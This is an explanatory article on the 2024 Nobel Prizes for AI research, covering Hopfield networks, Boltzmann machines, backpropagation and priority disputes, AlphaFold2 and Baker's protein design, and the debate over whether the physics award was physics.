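# The 2024 Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry awarded for AI research

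## What did the physics laureates invent, and does today's AI rest on it?

In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the Nobel Prizes in Physics and Chemistry each year, announced both prizes for work related to artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 October it awarded the physics prize to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning" with artificial neural networks. They shared 11 million Swedish kronor equally, according to the Academy's press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024). On 9 October the Academy announced the chemistry prize, also worth 11 million kronor. Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", and half jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google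 DeepMind "for protein structure prediction", according to the Academy's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024). Hassabis and Jumper's predictor, AlphaFold2, is also an artificial neural network.

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units called nodes. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one node influences another, and the network learns by adjusting its weights instead of following rules a programmer wrote for the task. The idea dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled a brain cell as a device that adds up weighted signals and then either fires or does not. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection grows stronger when the two cells it joins are repeatedly active together. Frank Rosenblatt designed a network for interpreting images in 1957, but in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert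 pointed out that such networks failed on problems as simple as "one or the other but not both". Funding dried up, and the field was still out of fashion when Hopfield began working on it.

### The Hopfield network

Hopfield wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from a fragment of it, whereas a conventional computer finds a stored item by its address. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a journal reference. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the whole entry, ideally even if the name is misspelled "Vannier". Hopfield proposed using a system with many stable states, each representing a memory. The fragment sets the starting state, and the system then moves to the nearest stable state.

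The network has N nodes, and the state s_i of node i is either 1 or 0. Every node connects to every other, with the same weight in both directions (w_ij = w_ji), and no node connects to itself. To recall something, set the nodes to the fragment and then pick nodes one at a time, at random. For the chosen node i, compute the weighted sum of the others,

h_i = Σ w_ij s_j (over all j other than i),

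and set s_i to 1 if h_i is above zero and to 0 otherwise. Carry on until no node would change.

The weights come from the patterns to be stored:

w_ij = Σ (2s_i − 1)(2s_j − 1) (over all stored patterns).

The expression 2s − 1 turns a 1 into +1 and a 0 into −1. Each pattern therefore adds 1 to the weight between two nodes if they have the same value in it and subtracts 1 if they differ. This rule puts Hebb's proposal into arithmetic form. Hopfield took it from earlier work, which he cited.

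Hopfield's argument that recall comes to rest depends on a single number for the whole network, its energy:

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j (over all pairs of nodes).

Physicists use the same formula for the energy of a magnet whose atoms each point one of two ways. When node i changes, only the terms of E that include it change, by a total of −h_i if the node switches on and +h_i if it switches off. A node switches on only when h_i is positive, and off only when h_i is zero or negative, so E never rises. This argument requires w_ij and w_ji to be equal. If they differed, node i would respond to one of them while the energy depended on both, and a change that lowered node i's share of the energy could raise the total. Since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) notes that this proves only that the network reaches a local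 low point, which may not be the intended memory.

A network of four nodes can show all of this. Suppose it stores the single pattern 1100. Nodes 1 and 2 have the same value, and so do nodes 3 and 4, so w_12 = w_34 = +1, and the other four weights are −1. The network starts from the damaged pattern 1000. Only one node is on, so no pair contributes to the energy and E = 0. If node 2 is updated first, its sum is h_2 = +1, so it switches on, and the state becomes 1100 with E = −1. Nodes 1 and 2 now each have a sum of +1 and stay on, while nodes 3 and 4 each have a sum of −2 and stay off, so the network has restored the pattern.

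The network also has false memories, which are stable states that nobody stored. The complement of the stored pattern, 0011, has the same energy of −1 and is just as stable, because the storage rule records only which nodes agree. The all-zero state is stable too. (If node 1 had been drawn before node 2, its sum of 0 would have switched it off and left the network at 0000.) Hopfield found that in larger networks the all-zero state has much higher energy than the stored memories and very rarely occurs, but other false memories do. With 30 nodes and five stored patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting points ended in a stored pattern or its complement, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

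Patterns also interfere with one another because they share the same weights. In Hopfield's simulations, a network of 100 nodes recalled five random patterns almost perfectly. When it stored 15 patterns, about half drifted to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up in quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per node. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later derived a limit of 0.138 for random patterns in a very large network whose nodes take the values +1 and −1. At that rate, a network with a thousand nodes and half a million weights holds roughly 140 patterns. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) judge this capacity too small for practical AI.

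### The Boltzmann machine

Hinton's collaborator Terrence Sejnowski had done his doctorate under Hopfield. Between 1983 and 1985, Sejnowski, Hinton and their co-workers turned the Hopfield network into one that learns the probabilities of patterns instead of storing individual patterns. They called it the Boltzmann machine. They used Hopfield's energy function and cited him for it. *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) gives the fullest account.

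They made the updates random. A Hopfield network only ever moves downhill, which suits a memory but is a nuisance if the aim is to find the best of many possible interpretations of, say, an image. In a Boltzmann machine node i switches on with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−h_i / T)),

where T plays the part of temperature. At a high T every node is close to tossing a coin, and as T approaches zero Hopfield's rule returns. In the four-node example, starting from 1000, node 2 switches on with a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 98% at T = 0.25.

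Such a network never stops changing state, but the share of time it spends in each state eventually settles. That share is proportional to exp(−E/T), the distribution that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann found for the molecules of a gas. At T = 1, the state 1100 (E = −1) is therefore e, or about 2.7, times as likely as 1000 (E = 0). The network spends about a fifth of its time in 1100, another fifth in 0011, and the rest spread over the other fourteen states.

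The other addition was hidden nodes, which don't directly represent any part of the data. For example, a rule might require three visible nodes to always show an even number of 1s, which allows only 000, 011, 101 and 110. Any two of these nodes show all four combinations equally often, so weights between pairs of visible nodes can't express the rule. A hidden node connected to all three can help express it.

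That leaves the question of how to find the weights, above all those of hidden nodes, for which the data give no correct values. Ackley and colleagues measured the mismatch between the data's probabilities and the network's, and worked out how it changes with each weight. Because the logarithm of a state's probability depends on its energy, and the energy is a plain sum of weights, nearly everything cancels. The rule that remains is

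change in w_ij = ε (p_ij − p′_ij).

Here p_ij is how often nodes i and j are on together while the data hold the visible nodes fixed, p′_ij is how often they are on together when the network runs freely, and ε is a small step size. If two nodes are on together more often with the data than without, the weight between them increases. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) compared the two phases to waking and dreaming. The rule makes patterns from the waking phase more probable and patterns from the dreaming phase less probable. Each weight change needs information only from the two nodes it connects, but it improves the fit of the whole network.

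Ackley and colleagues called their algorithm "very slow". Both averages are valid only once the network has reached its settled distribution, so every small correction to the weights requires two long simulations, one with data and one without. Settling also slows as learning makes the weights larger.

### From the 1980s to current systems

The method that trains today's networks came from a different design. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation, for networks in which signals run one way, from an input layer through hidden layers to an output. The network processes an example, and the algorithm measures the error at the output. It then works backwards one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to compute how sensitive the error is to each node's input. Each weight's contribution is the signal that entered its connection multiplied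 by the sensitivity at the node the connection feeds. One backward pass gives this figure for every weight, and the algorithm moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The method uses no temperature and does not require the network to reach equilibrium.

Backpropagation worked well in networks with a couple of layers, but at around five, some of the sensitivities became so small that training took impractically long. A version of the Boltzmann machine helped solve this problem. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, connections run only between visible and hidden nodes, so all the hidden nodes can update in a single step once the visible nodes are set to the data. In 2002 Hinton found a shortcut for the free-running phase, which was to let the hidden nodes produce one reconstruction of the data, update them once more, and stop. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye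 Teh used this method to train a deep network one layer at a time, treating each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine. Backpropagation then only had to fine-tune weights that were already sensible. In 2009 two of Hinton's students used the same approach to beat existing methods for recognising fragments of speech, and by 2012 a system built on it was running in Google's Android phones.

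This method fell out of use as researchers found other ways to set the starting weights and graphics processors became fast enough to train large networks by backpropagation from scratch. "It was kind of a hacky thing, but it worked," Graham Taylor, a former doctoral student of Hinton's, recalled in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024).

The Academy's press release went further than the word "enable" in the citation, describing the laureates' methods as the foundation of today's powerful machine learning. The school slides in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Discoveries behind AI* (2024) extend the claim to the development of AI in general. This is hard to defend as an account of how current systems work. Hinton told the audience in Stockholm that all neural networks now use backpropagation and that restricted Boltzmann machines are no longer in use. He called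 them "historical enzymes", which helped a reaction along and then dropped out of it. The physics committee conceded much the same in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the technical document that explains the prize. It described the Boltzmann machine as "initially of limited use" and noted that other methods later matched the pre-training.

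Hopfield's work has a technical link to attention, the operation large language models use to compare one item with many others and return a blend weighted towards the best matches. Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese pioneer of neural network theory, wrote that associative memory, in generalised form, "is now used as an attention mechanism" (Amari (2024), in *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari*). The algebra matches only for a much later relative of Hopfield's network with a different energy function, and only when the items compared and the items blended are the same stored patterns. As Dehghani points out, language models generally keep the two separate and do not run until they reach an energy minimum. Even where the algebra matches, that does not show that associative memory led to attention.

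The historical case is stronger. Krotov and colleagues credit the 1982 paper as the main reason the long slump in neural network research ended (Krotov has worked with Hopfield), and many physicists entered the field during the 1980s. The best evidence for Hinton's influence probably comes from Taylor. He called it "arguable" whether graphics processors would have made the difference anyway, but held that the excitement over restricted Boltzmann machines brought in students and new ways of thinking, and that without it "it wouldn't have happened the same way".

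That seems right, though the claim is modest and a former student is not a neutral judge. There is also evidence on the other side, some of it in the committee's own account. From the mid-1990s, networks that Yann LeCun and co-workers trained by backpropagation, without Boltzmann machines, were reading handwritten digits on bank cheques. Deep learning would quite possibly have developed from that work, perhaps some years later. So "enable" is fair if it means that the honoured work helped to revive the field and then to convince researchers that deep networks could learn. Of everything Hinton worked on, backpropagation has by far the best claim to enable current AI in the plain sense of the word. The scientific background discusses it at some length, but the press release does not mention it. It is easy to see why the critic Gary Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*,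 found it unclear what exactly Hinton had won for.

### Who was first?

Some researchers object that the laureates did not originate these ideas. The harshest critic is Jürgen Schmidhuber, scientific director of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. In March 2025, he replied to a mailing-list notice of a panel on the prize (Bradford (2025), in *IAIFI Research Panel*) by calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". Schmidhuber has a stake in how this history is told because he co-invented long short-term memory, a widely used network for sequences, but he supports the charge with dates and papers.

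The dispute over credit centres on Amari, who in 1972 published a network that stores patterns as correlations in its weights and recalls them from similar patterns. Hopfield's 1982 paper cites two Amari papers, from 1977 and 1978, but not that one. Amari himself takes a milder view, saying in an interview, JST's *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, that the laureates "re-discovered our ideas and advanced them" and attributing the misplaced citations to some kind of mistake. William Little also studied networks of on/off nodes, in 1974. Hopfield cited him and explained that Little's model differed because its nodes all updated in step and the timing of their signals was central.

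The critics are right about the basic design. Associative memory in a network with feedback was about a decade old. Hopfield added the energy, with the proof that a network updated one node at a time must come to rest, and a measurement of how much such a memory can hold. Schmidhuber grants both additions but gives little weight to the first, because he thinks it hardly matters in practice whether nodes update singly or all together. But it can matter. If the four-node network above starts again from 1000 and every node applies the same threshold rule at once, node 1 switches off as node 2 switches on, which gives 0100. At the next step they swap back, so the network alternates between the two states forever and recalls nothing. This is a toy case, but Hopfield's proof rules out exactly this failure when nodes update one at a time. Hinton and Sejnowski also needed the energy, because the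 Boltzmann machine depends on exp(−E/T).

Stephen Grossberg, another early theorist, has a separate complaint about the continuous-valued model that Hopfield published in 1984. In an October 2024 mailing-list post, Grossberg traced that model to his own papers of 1967 to 1972. He and Michael Cohen had also published related stability results in 1983.

The objection to the 1985 paper is that others had already trained hidden layers: Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa in Ukraine in 1965, and Amari in 1967, by a method similar to backpropagation. Ackley and colleagues cited neither the 1965 nor the 1967 work, and their account of a long history of failure in the search for such algorithms was at best incomplete. Still, their result was different. They showed how a network with hidden nodes can learn a whole probability distribution by a rule that uses only local information, and Schmidhuber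 names no earlier work that does this.

The committee's account of backpropagation needed little correction. It wrote that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" the method, and it cited Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis and a 1982 paper by Paul Werbos. It credited the three with showing in 1986 that hidden layers trained this way learn to do what networks without them cannot, and Schmidhuber accepts that they demonstrated something like this.

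None of this establishes plagiarism in the usual sense of copying. Schmidhuber allows that the original omissions may have been unintentional and bases his charge on what came afterwards. For instance, Hopfield's 2007 survey of Hopfield networks still left out Amari's 1972 paper. This is a reasonable complaint about credit, but it is weaker against the committee, because the scientific background cites Amari's paper, along with Little and Kaoru Nakano, who published a similar memory also in 1972. However, it cites them only by reference number, in one sentence about models inspired by magnets, and it leaves out the work of 1965 and 1967 on training hidden layers.

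## What did the chemistry laureates achieve, and how much of it was AI?

Biologists were already using AlphaFold2 routinely when Hassabis and Jumper won half of the chemistry prize for it. Baker won the other half for protein design, and the design the Academy singled out involved no neural network.

A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid. It folds into a three-dimensional shape that governs what the protein does, such as digesting food or recognising a virus. Christian Anfinsen, who won the chemistry prize in 1972, found that a protein unfolded in the laboratory returns to the same shape on its own. The sequence of amino acids must therefore largely determine the shape, so in principle a computer could work out the shape from the sequence, a task called protein structure prediction. In protein design, the reverse task, a researcher chooses a shape and looks for a sequence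 that will fold into it.

Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of it, but measuring one structure can take months or years. By 2024, the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive, held about 200,000 measured structures, while researchers knew the sequences of more than 200 million proteins. These figures come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the scientific background to the prize.

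A computer cannot check every possible shape of a protein. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, shapes to try. Simulating the physics works better. In 2010 a team that included Jumper simulated every atom of several small proteins until they folded correctly, but the method took far too much computation for larger proteins.

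### Clues from evolution

The successful approach relies on evolution. Related proteins in different species mostly share a shape even where their sequences differ. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other, or the protein may fail, as the blogger couteiral explains in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*. Suppose position 20 carries a positive charge and position 75 a negative one, so that they attract. A mutation that makes position 20 negative would push them apart, and a second mutation that makes position 75 positive would restore the attraction. When researchers see two positions change together across many species, they can infer that the two are probably close together in the folded protein.

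Researchers had this idea by the mid-1990s, but for twenty years it gave poor results. One reason was that if position A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together even if they don't touch. Later methods separated the direct links from the indirect ones, some by fitting an energy function with a term for each pair of positions, much like a Boltzmann machine without hidden nodes. Accuracy rose sharply in 2016.

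In 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold used an image-recognition network to turn such correlations into a map of distances, and a separate step then built a shape to fit the map. On the hardest proteins it scored about 60 out of 100 on GDT, which is roughly the percentage of amino acids that lie close enough to their measured positions. The best earlier methods had averaged below 40.

### How AlphaFold2 works

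DeepMind then started again with a new design, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. AlphaFold2 takes a protein's sequence, searches databases for related sequences, and lines them up in a table with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. It can also use the structure of a related protein from the Protein Data Bank, but it doesn't need one.

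Alongside this alignment, the network keeps a map with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each entry is a list of numbers that comes to encode how the two are positioned relative to each other. DeepMind's Evoformer, a stack of 48 blocks, refines the alignment and the map together. To update the entry for positions i and j, each block multiplies numbers it has computed for i and j within each sequence, then adds up the products over all the sequences. Hopfield's storage rule has the same form, but training determines which numbers AlphaFold2 multiplies. The map in turn influences which positions the network's attention operation compares within the alignment.

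The entries in the map also have to agree with one another. If i is 5 ångströms from k, and k is 6 ångströms from j, then i and j cannot be more than 11 ångströms apart. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The Evoformer therefore updates each pair from the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to. In simplified form, one of these updates is

change in z_ij = Σ a_ik b_jk (over all k),

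where z_ij is the entry for the pair i and j, and the network computes a_ik and b_jk from the entries for the other two pairs. Attention operations work around the same triangles. Nothing in the program forces the distances to be consistent, but this arrangement makes consistency much easier to learn.

A second part, the structure module, turns the map into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, and the module repeatedly computes how far to move and turn each one. Neighbours in the chain needn't stay joined during this process, so the module can correct one region without moving the rest of the protein. It then adds the side groups that stick out from the main chain.

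AlphaFold2 runs its network four times, feeding each result into the next pass. Jumper and colleagues extracted the intermediate structure after every block to see how quickly the network reached its final structure. It found the final shape of one protein within the first few blocks, but kept rearranging the pieces of ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, through nearly all of them.

The program also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around it matches the true one. Across 10,795 proteins with structures newer than the training data, the correlation between average confidence and measured accuracy was 0.76. The score is useful because a single prediction may contain both reliable and unreliable regions.

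DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank. It then ran the network on about 350,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a fresh copy on both these and the measured structures. A training run took about 11 days. In an essay, couteiral puts the cost at roughly $80,000 in 2026 prices, which is tiny by the standards of large AI models.

### The blind test

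The evidence for AlphaFold2's accuracy comes mainly from the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994 and which takes place every two years. The organisers give competing teams only the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet made public. Independent scientists then compare the predictions with the measured structures. In 2020 about 100 teams worked on around 100 proteins in the 14th round (CASP14), according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020).

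AlphaFold2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best entrant, with the worst-fitting 5% of each protein left out of both figures. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reports that AlphaFold2's median GDT score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest targets. Moult regards a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment, and roughly two thirds of the predictions exceeded that. Baker's group came second, with a summed score of 92.1 to AlphaFold2's 244.0, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

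Because the answers were secret, DeepMind could not have tuned its program to them. The program was also accurate on other proteins. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 newer structures with no close relative in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 Å. This is a little worse, but they measured it over whole chains, so two well-predicted parts still add to the error if they are slightly misplaced relative to each other. Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, told DeepMind that its models had allowed his group to solve a structure they had been stuck on for almost a decade.

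### Baker's protein design

Baker's breakthrough came 17 years earlier. Researchers had already used computers to find new sequences for existing protein shapes, most notably in 1997, when Bassil Dahiyat and Stephen Mayo redesigned a protein fragment of 28 amino acids. Baker's group wanted to make a protein with a shape that nobody had found in nature.

Its main tool was Rosetta, a program it had developed in the late 1990s to predict structures. Rosetta assembles a protein from short fragments of known ones and searches for an arrangement with low energy. This energy is a sum of terms from physics and chemistry, such as the attraction and repulsion between atoms, hydrogen bonds, and the effect of the surrounding water.

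*Design of a Novel Globular Protein Fold with Atomic-Level Accuracy* (2003) describes the work. Kuhlman, Dantas and colleagues sketched a fold absent from the Protein Data Bank, with two helices and a five-stranded sheet, and Rosetta built 172 rough backbones to match. For each backbone, the program then searched for a low-energy sequence among about 10^186 combinations of amino acids and side-group positions. The results were disappointing because the atoms packed less well than in natural proteins. A backbone drawn without regard to its side groups may have no sequence that suits it.

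The group therefore had Rosetta alternate between looking for a better sequence with the backbone fixed and adjusting the backbone with the sequence fixed. The program accepted any backbone move that lowered the energy, and accepted a move that raised it by ΔE with probability exp(−ΔE/T). This is the same exponential factor as in the Boltzmann machine. Over 15 rounds, the backbone of the eventual design shifted by only 1.1 Å, but 69% of its amino acids changed.

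The group named this protein Top7. It has 93 amino acids, and its sequence resembles that of no known protein. When the researchers made it in bacteria and crystallised it, its backbone matched the design to 1.17 Å. It was also stable, with almost no sign of unfolding at 98 °C.

At the time, the best predictions for natural proteins of similar length were off by more than 4 Å. Design was far ahead, but designers have an advantage because they can keep changing the sequence until it strongly favours one shape. Anyone predicting a natural structure must work with the sequence that evolution produced, including parts that help the protein function but make it less stable.

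Designing a protein to perform a function was harder than giving it a particular shape. Baker's group reported its first new enzymes in 2008, but they were slower than natural ones, and researchers had to improve them through rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory. The group had more immediate success with proteins that bind to particular molecules, such as steroids.

Baker's prize-winning work "did not employ machine learning", as Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* pointed out. Rosetta used data for its fragments and to set some of the numbers in its energy function, but people chose the function's terms. Baker's group has since adopted neural networks. In 2021 it published RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor with an architecture similar to AlphaFold2's, and in 2023 RFdiffusion, which creates new backbones by starting from random noise and removing it step by step,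 as AI image generators do. The scientific background mentions RoseTTAFold in one sentence and bases Baker's award on Rosetta and Top7. Half is therefore a fair estimate of how much of the chemistry prize was for AI.

### Who deserves the credit for AlphaFold2?

Even the AlphaFold2 half drew heavily on earlier biology. David Jones, a bioinformatician at University College London who worked with DeepMind on the first AlphaFold, told Scientific American, "I don't think AlphaFold involves any radical change in the underlying science". Others were already using co-evolution to predict structures, and some had built it into deep neural networks. Jones credited DeepMind with seamlessly putting the pieces together. On the day of the announcement, Jumper rejected the idea that his team had simply "pressed the AI button". He described a long process of trying different ways to build biologists' knowledge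 of proteins into the network.

These accounts are compatible. Jones is right about the underlying science, but the engineering was also a substantial achievement. The other leading teams at CASP14 could use the same public structures and the same idea about co-evolution, yet the best of them had a median error almost three times AlphaFold2's. The design of the network must explain much of that gap. When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the network in turn, they found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy.

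AlphaFold depended on data that other scientists had collected. Jumper said of the Protein Data Bank that "each data point is years of effort from someone," and the scientific background acknowledges that the laureates' work would have been impossible without the scientists who filled it. James Rothman made a similar point in *Starting at Go* (2023), when Hassabis and Jumper won a Lasker Award for AlphaFold. AlphaFold2 also relied on sequence databases, and leaving out two large collections, which included sequences from soil and seawater, cut its average CASP14 score by 6.1 points.

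A Nobel Prize in science can go to at most three people. The AlphaFold2 paper has 34 authors, and because Baker took one place, the Academy could honour only two of them. Jumper and Hassabis, who led the work, were the natural choices, but the limit gives a poor picture of how the research was done. The Top7 paper has six authors, of whom Brian Kuhlman and Gautam Dantas were joint first authors.

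### What AlphaFold2 leaves unsolved

AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's final structure, but not how the protein folds into it. The network's intermediate structures are not stages of real folding, since the structure module starts with every amino acid at the same point and allows breaks in the chain. The folding process remains a separate field of research.

Many proteins also move between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold2 is designed to predict the one most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. Predicting several shapes remains difficult for newer methods. CASP16, held in 2024, included ten targets with several distinct shapes. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that the assessors counted five as partial successes, but only one yielded an accurate structure for a previously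 unknown shape. The effects of mutations also remain hard to model, as Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) note in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*. This is a serious gap for medicine, where researchers often need to know what one changed amino acid does.

These weaknesses suggest that AlphaFold2 has not fully learned the energies that hold proteins together, though it may have learned them in part. The scientific background argues that the network does more than recognise patterns, because proteins have vastly more possible shapes than the Protein Data Bank has examples, and suggests that it has in effect learned these energies. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network uses related sequences mainly to find the rough shape and depends on them much less when refining it. But accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than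 about 30 sequences, and a network that had fully learned the energies should cope better both with mutations and with proteins that have few known related sequences.

### The record since 2020

DeepMind and its partners used AlphaFold2 to predict structures for nearly all of the 200 million known proteins. Before that, experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reported that more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold2 by October 2024, though this count doesn't measure how much of their research depended on the predictions. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported that in May 2026 an open-source tool, ESMFold2, added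 an atlas that greatly expanded the set of predicted proteins.

Predictions of single proteins have little accuracy left to gain. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, judge that most of the best predictions in 2024 agreed with experiment about as closely as measurement error allows. AlphaFold 3, which appeared that year and also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, brought only a modest improvement. Groups of proteins that bind together are harder to predict. Even the leading teams predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. Deep learning did no better than older methods on RNA. AlphaFold 3 placed drug-like molecules on proteins accurately enough for a working chemist about half the time, and those targets were fairly easy.

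The organisers described these results as a "performance plateau" and designed the 2026 round, CASP17, around the weak areas (CASP, 2026). A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places in CASP17, including for immune complexes such as an antibody attached to its target. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that the team ran several prediction engines in parallel and selected the best candidates. Rankings alone don't show whether the plateau has ended.

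The blogger couteiral blames the slowdown on reliance on co-evolution. This is convincing for antibodies, because the body develops them afresh against each new threat, so an antibody and its target have no long shared history to learn from. Kryshtafovych and colleagues give the same explanation for antibodies but attribute the failure on RNA mainly to a shortage of measured structures. General-purpose AI has not removed the need for such data either. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents could predict structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately without them.

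AI has been slower to produce medicines than protein structures. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold's successors. In February 2026, the company reported that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test with drug-like molecules. It raised $5 billion that November, when its first drugs were still on their way "towards clinical trials", according to Hassabis's statement for Isomorphic Labs (2026).

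Baker's field, protein design, reached patients sooner. In 2022 South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that uses a self-assembling protein particle from Baker's institute at the University of Washington. Researchers there had designed the particle with Rosetta before the institute turned to neural networks.

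## Was the physics prize really for physics, or for AI?

Proteins are molecules, so AlphaFold2's subject was plainly chemistry, whatever chemists thought of its methods. The physics prize was harder to defend, and physicists began arguing about it on social media within moments of the announcement. Jonathan Pritchard, an astrophysicist at Imperial College London, wrote that it was "hard to see that this is a physics discovery" and added, "Guess the Nobel got hit by AI hype." The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told Scientific American that the research "falls into the field of computer science". She also regretted the lost publicity. Prize day is when friends and relatives remember that they know a physicist and ask what the award is about, she said, "But not this year." This second complaint assumes that the work isn't physics, since otherwise physicists could have explained the award as usual.

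The fullest objection came the next day in *A Nobel prize in physics for something that is not physics* (2024), a post on the blog Triton Station by a scientist at Case Western Reserve University. The Nobel Prize website had a poll that mentioned the physics equations behind machine learning. The blogger replied that by this reasoning all of chemistry would be applied atomic physics, since molecules consist of atoms, and that a program that borrows equations from physics is still only "fancy programming, not physics".

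Other physicists welcomed the award. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, said that physics "is becoming wider and wider" and now includes areas that did not exist before or did not count as physics. Matt Strassler of Harvard said the research mixed physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience, and that "it belongs to all of these fields". Lenka Zdeborová, who studies the statistical physics of computation, argued that researchers need physicists' way of thinking to understand machine learning. Her argument gives physicists a good reason to study neural networks, but it doesn't settle whether inventing them was physics. The physicist Gerardo Adesso wrote in *Is AI Research Physics?* (2024) that he was more surprised by how many colleagues objected than by the award itself.

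Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what makes work physics, which could be its subject matter, its method, or its usefulness to physicists. Hopfield's and Hinton's work meet these criteria to different degrees.

### Subject matter

*Is AI physics or chemistry?* (Davies, 2024) quotes David Vivancos, who runs an AI company, as saying that physics "is tied to something physical". By that standard, an artificial neural network is not physics, because its nodes and weights are just numbers in a program.

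Hopfield's work can partly be defended as physics because he meant his network as a model of the brain, which is a physical object. The model was very simplified, with features that real neurons lack, such as symmetric connections and a tendency to settle into fixed states. But physicists often simplify, and later experiments supported part of the picture. Theorists extended Hopfield's network to store a continuous quantity, such as a direction, by giving it a ring of stable states instead of separate ones. Researchers have since found neurons in the fly brain that appear to behave this way and are laid out in a ring, as the Princeton physicist William Bialek recounts (Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*). Bialek also considers this the first physics prize to recognise biological physics, though he is not a neutral source, since he describes Hopfield as a mentor and friend.

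Hinton's position is weaker. He, too, wanted to understand the brain, but the committee honoured him for machine learning, and the school slides from Nobel Prize Outreach quote him describing himself as someone who "doesn't really know what field he's in". The Boltzmann machine does have some connection to real neurons. In 2006 Bialek and colleagues reported that they could describe the joint activity of a group of neurons using only interactions between pairs, as in a Boltzmann machine without hidden nodes. Sejnowski then showed Bialek an email exchange in which he and Hinton were delighted that brains might be Boltzmann machines after all. Bialek thought this went a bit beyond the evidence. Backpropagation is even less plausible as a description of nature. Sara Solla of Northwestern University told Physics Today that it is "a totally unrealistic mechanism in a real brain".

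### Method

The committee based its case for physics mainly on method. In its scientific background to the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences pointed to the two equations at the centre of Hopfield's network. One gives the weighted sum h_i, which has the same form as the Weiss molecular field, the combined effect of the other atoms in a magnet on any one of them. The other gives E, which is the formula for the magnet's energy. The committee considered the link to physics "obvious already from these two equations".

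On its own, this argument is open to the Triton Station objection, because shared algebra shows only an analogy, and people in many fields have borrowed formulas from physics without doing physics. But Hopfield also borrowed a way of reasoning from physics. Sound waves pass through every material, however its molecules interact, and he argued that a large network of neurons might likewise have properties that don't depend on the details of each neuron. He used this to justify simplifying the neurons so drastically. In 1984 he tested the idea by replacing the on/off nodes with continuous ones that obeyed the equations of an electronic circuit, and the network still worked as a memory.

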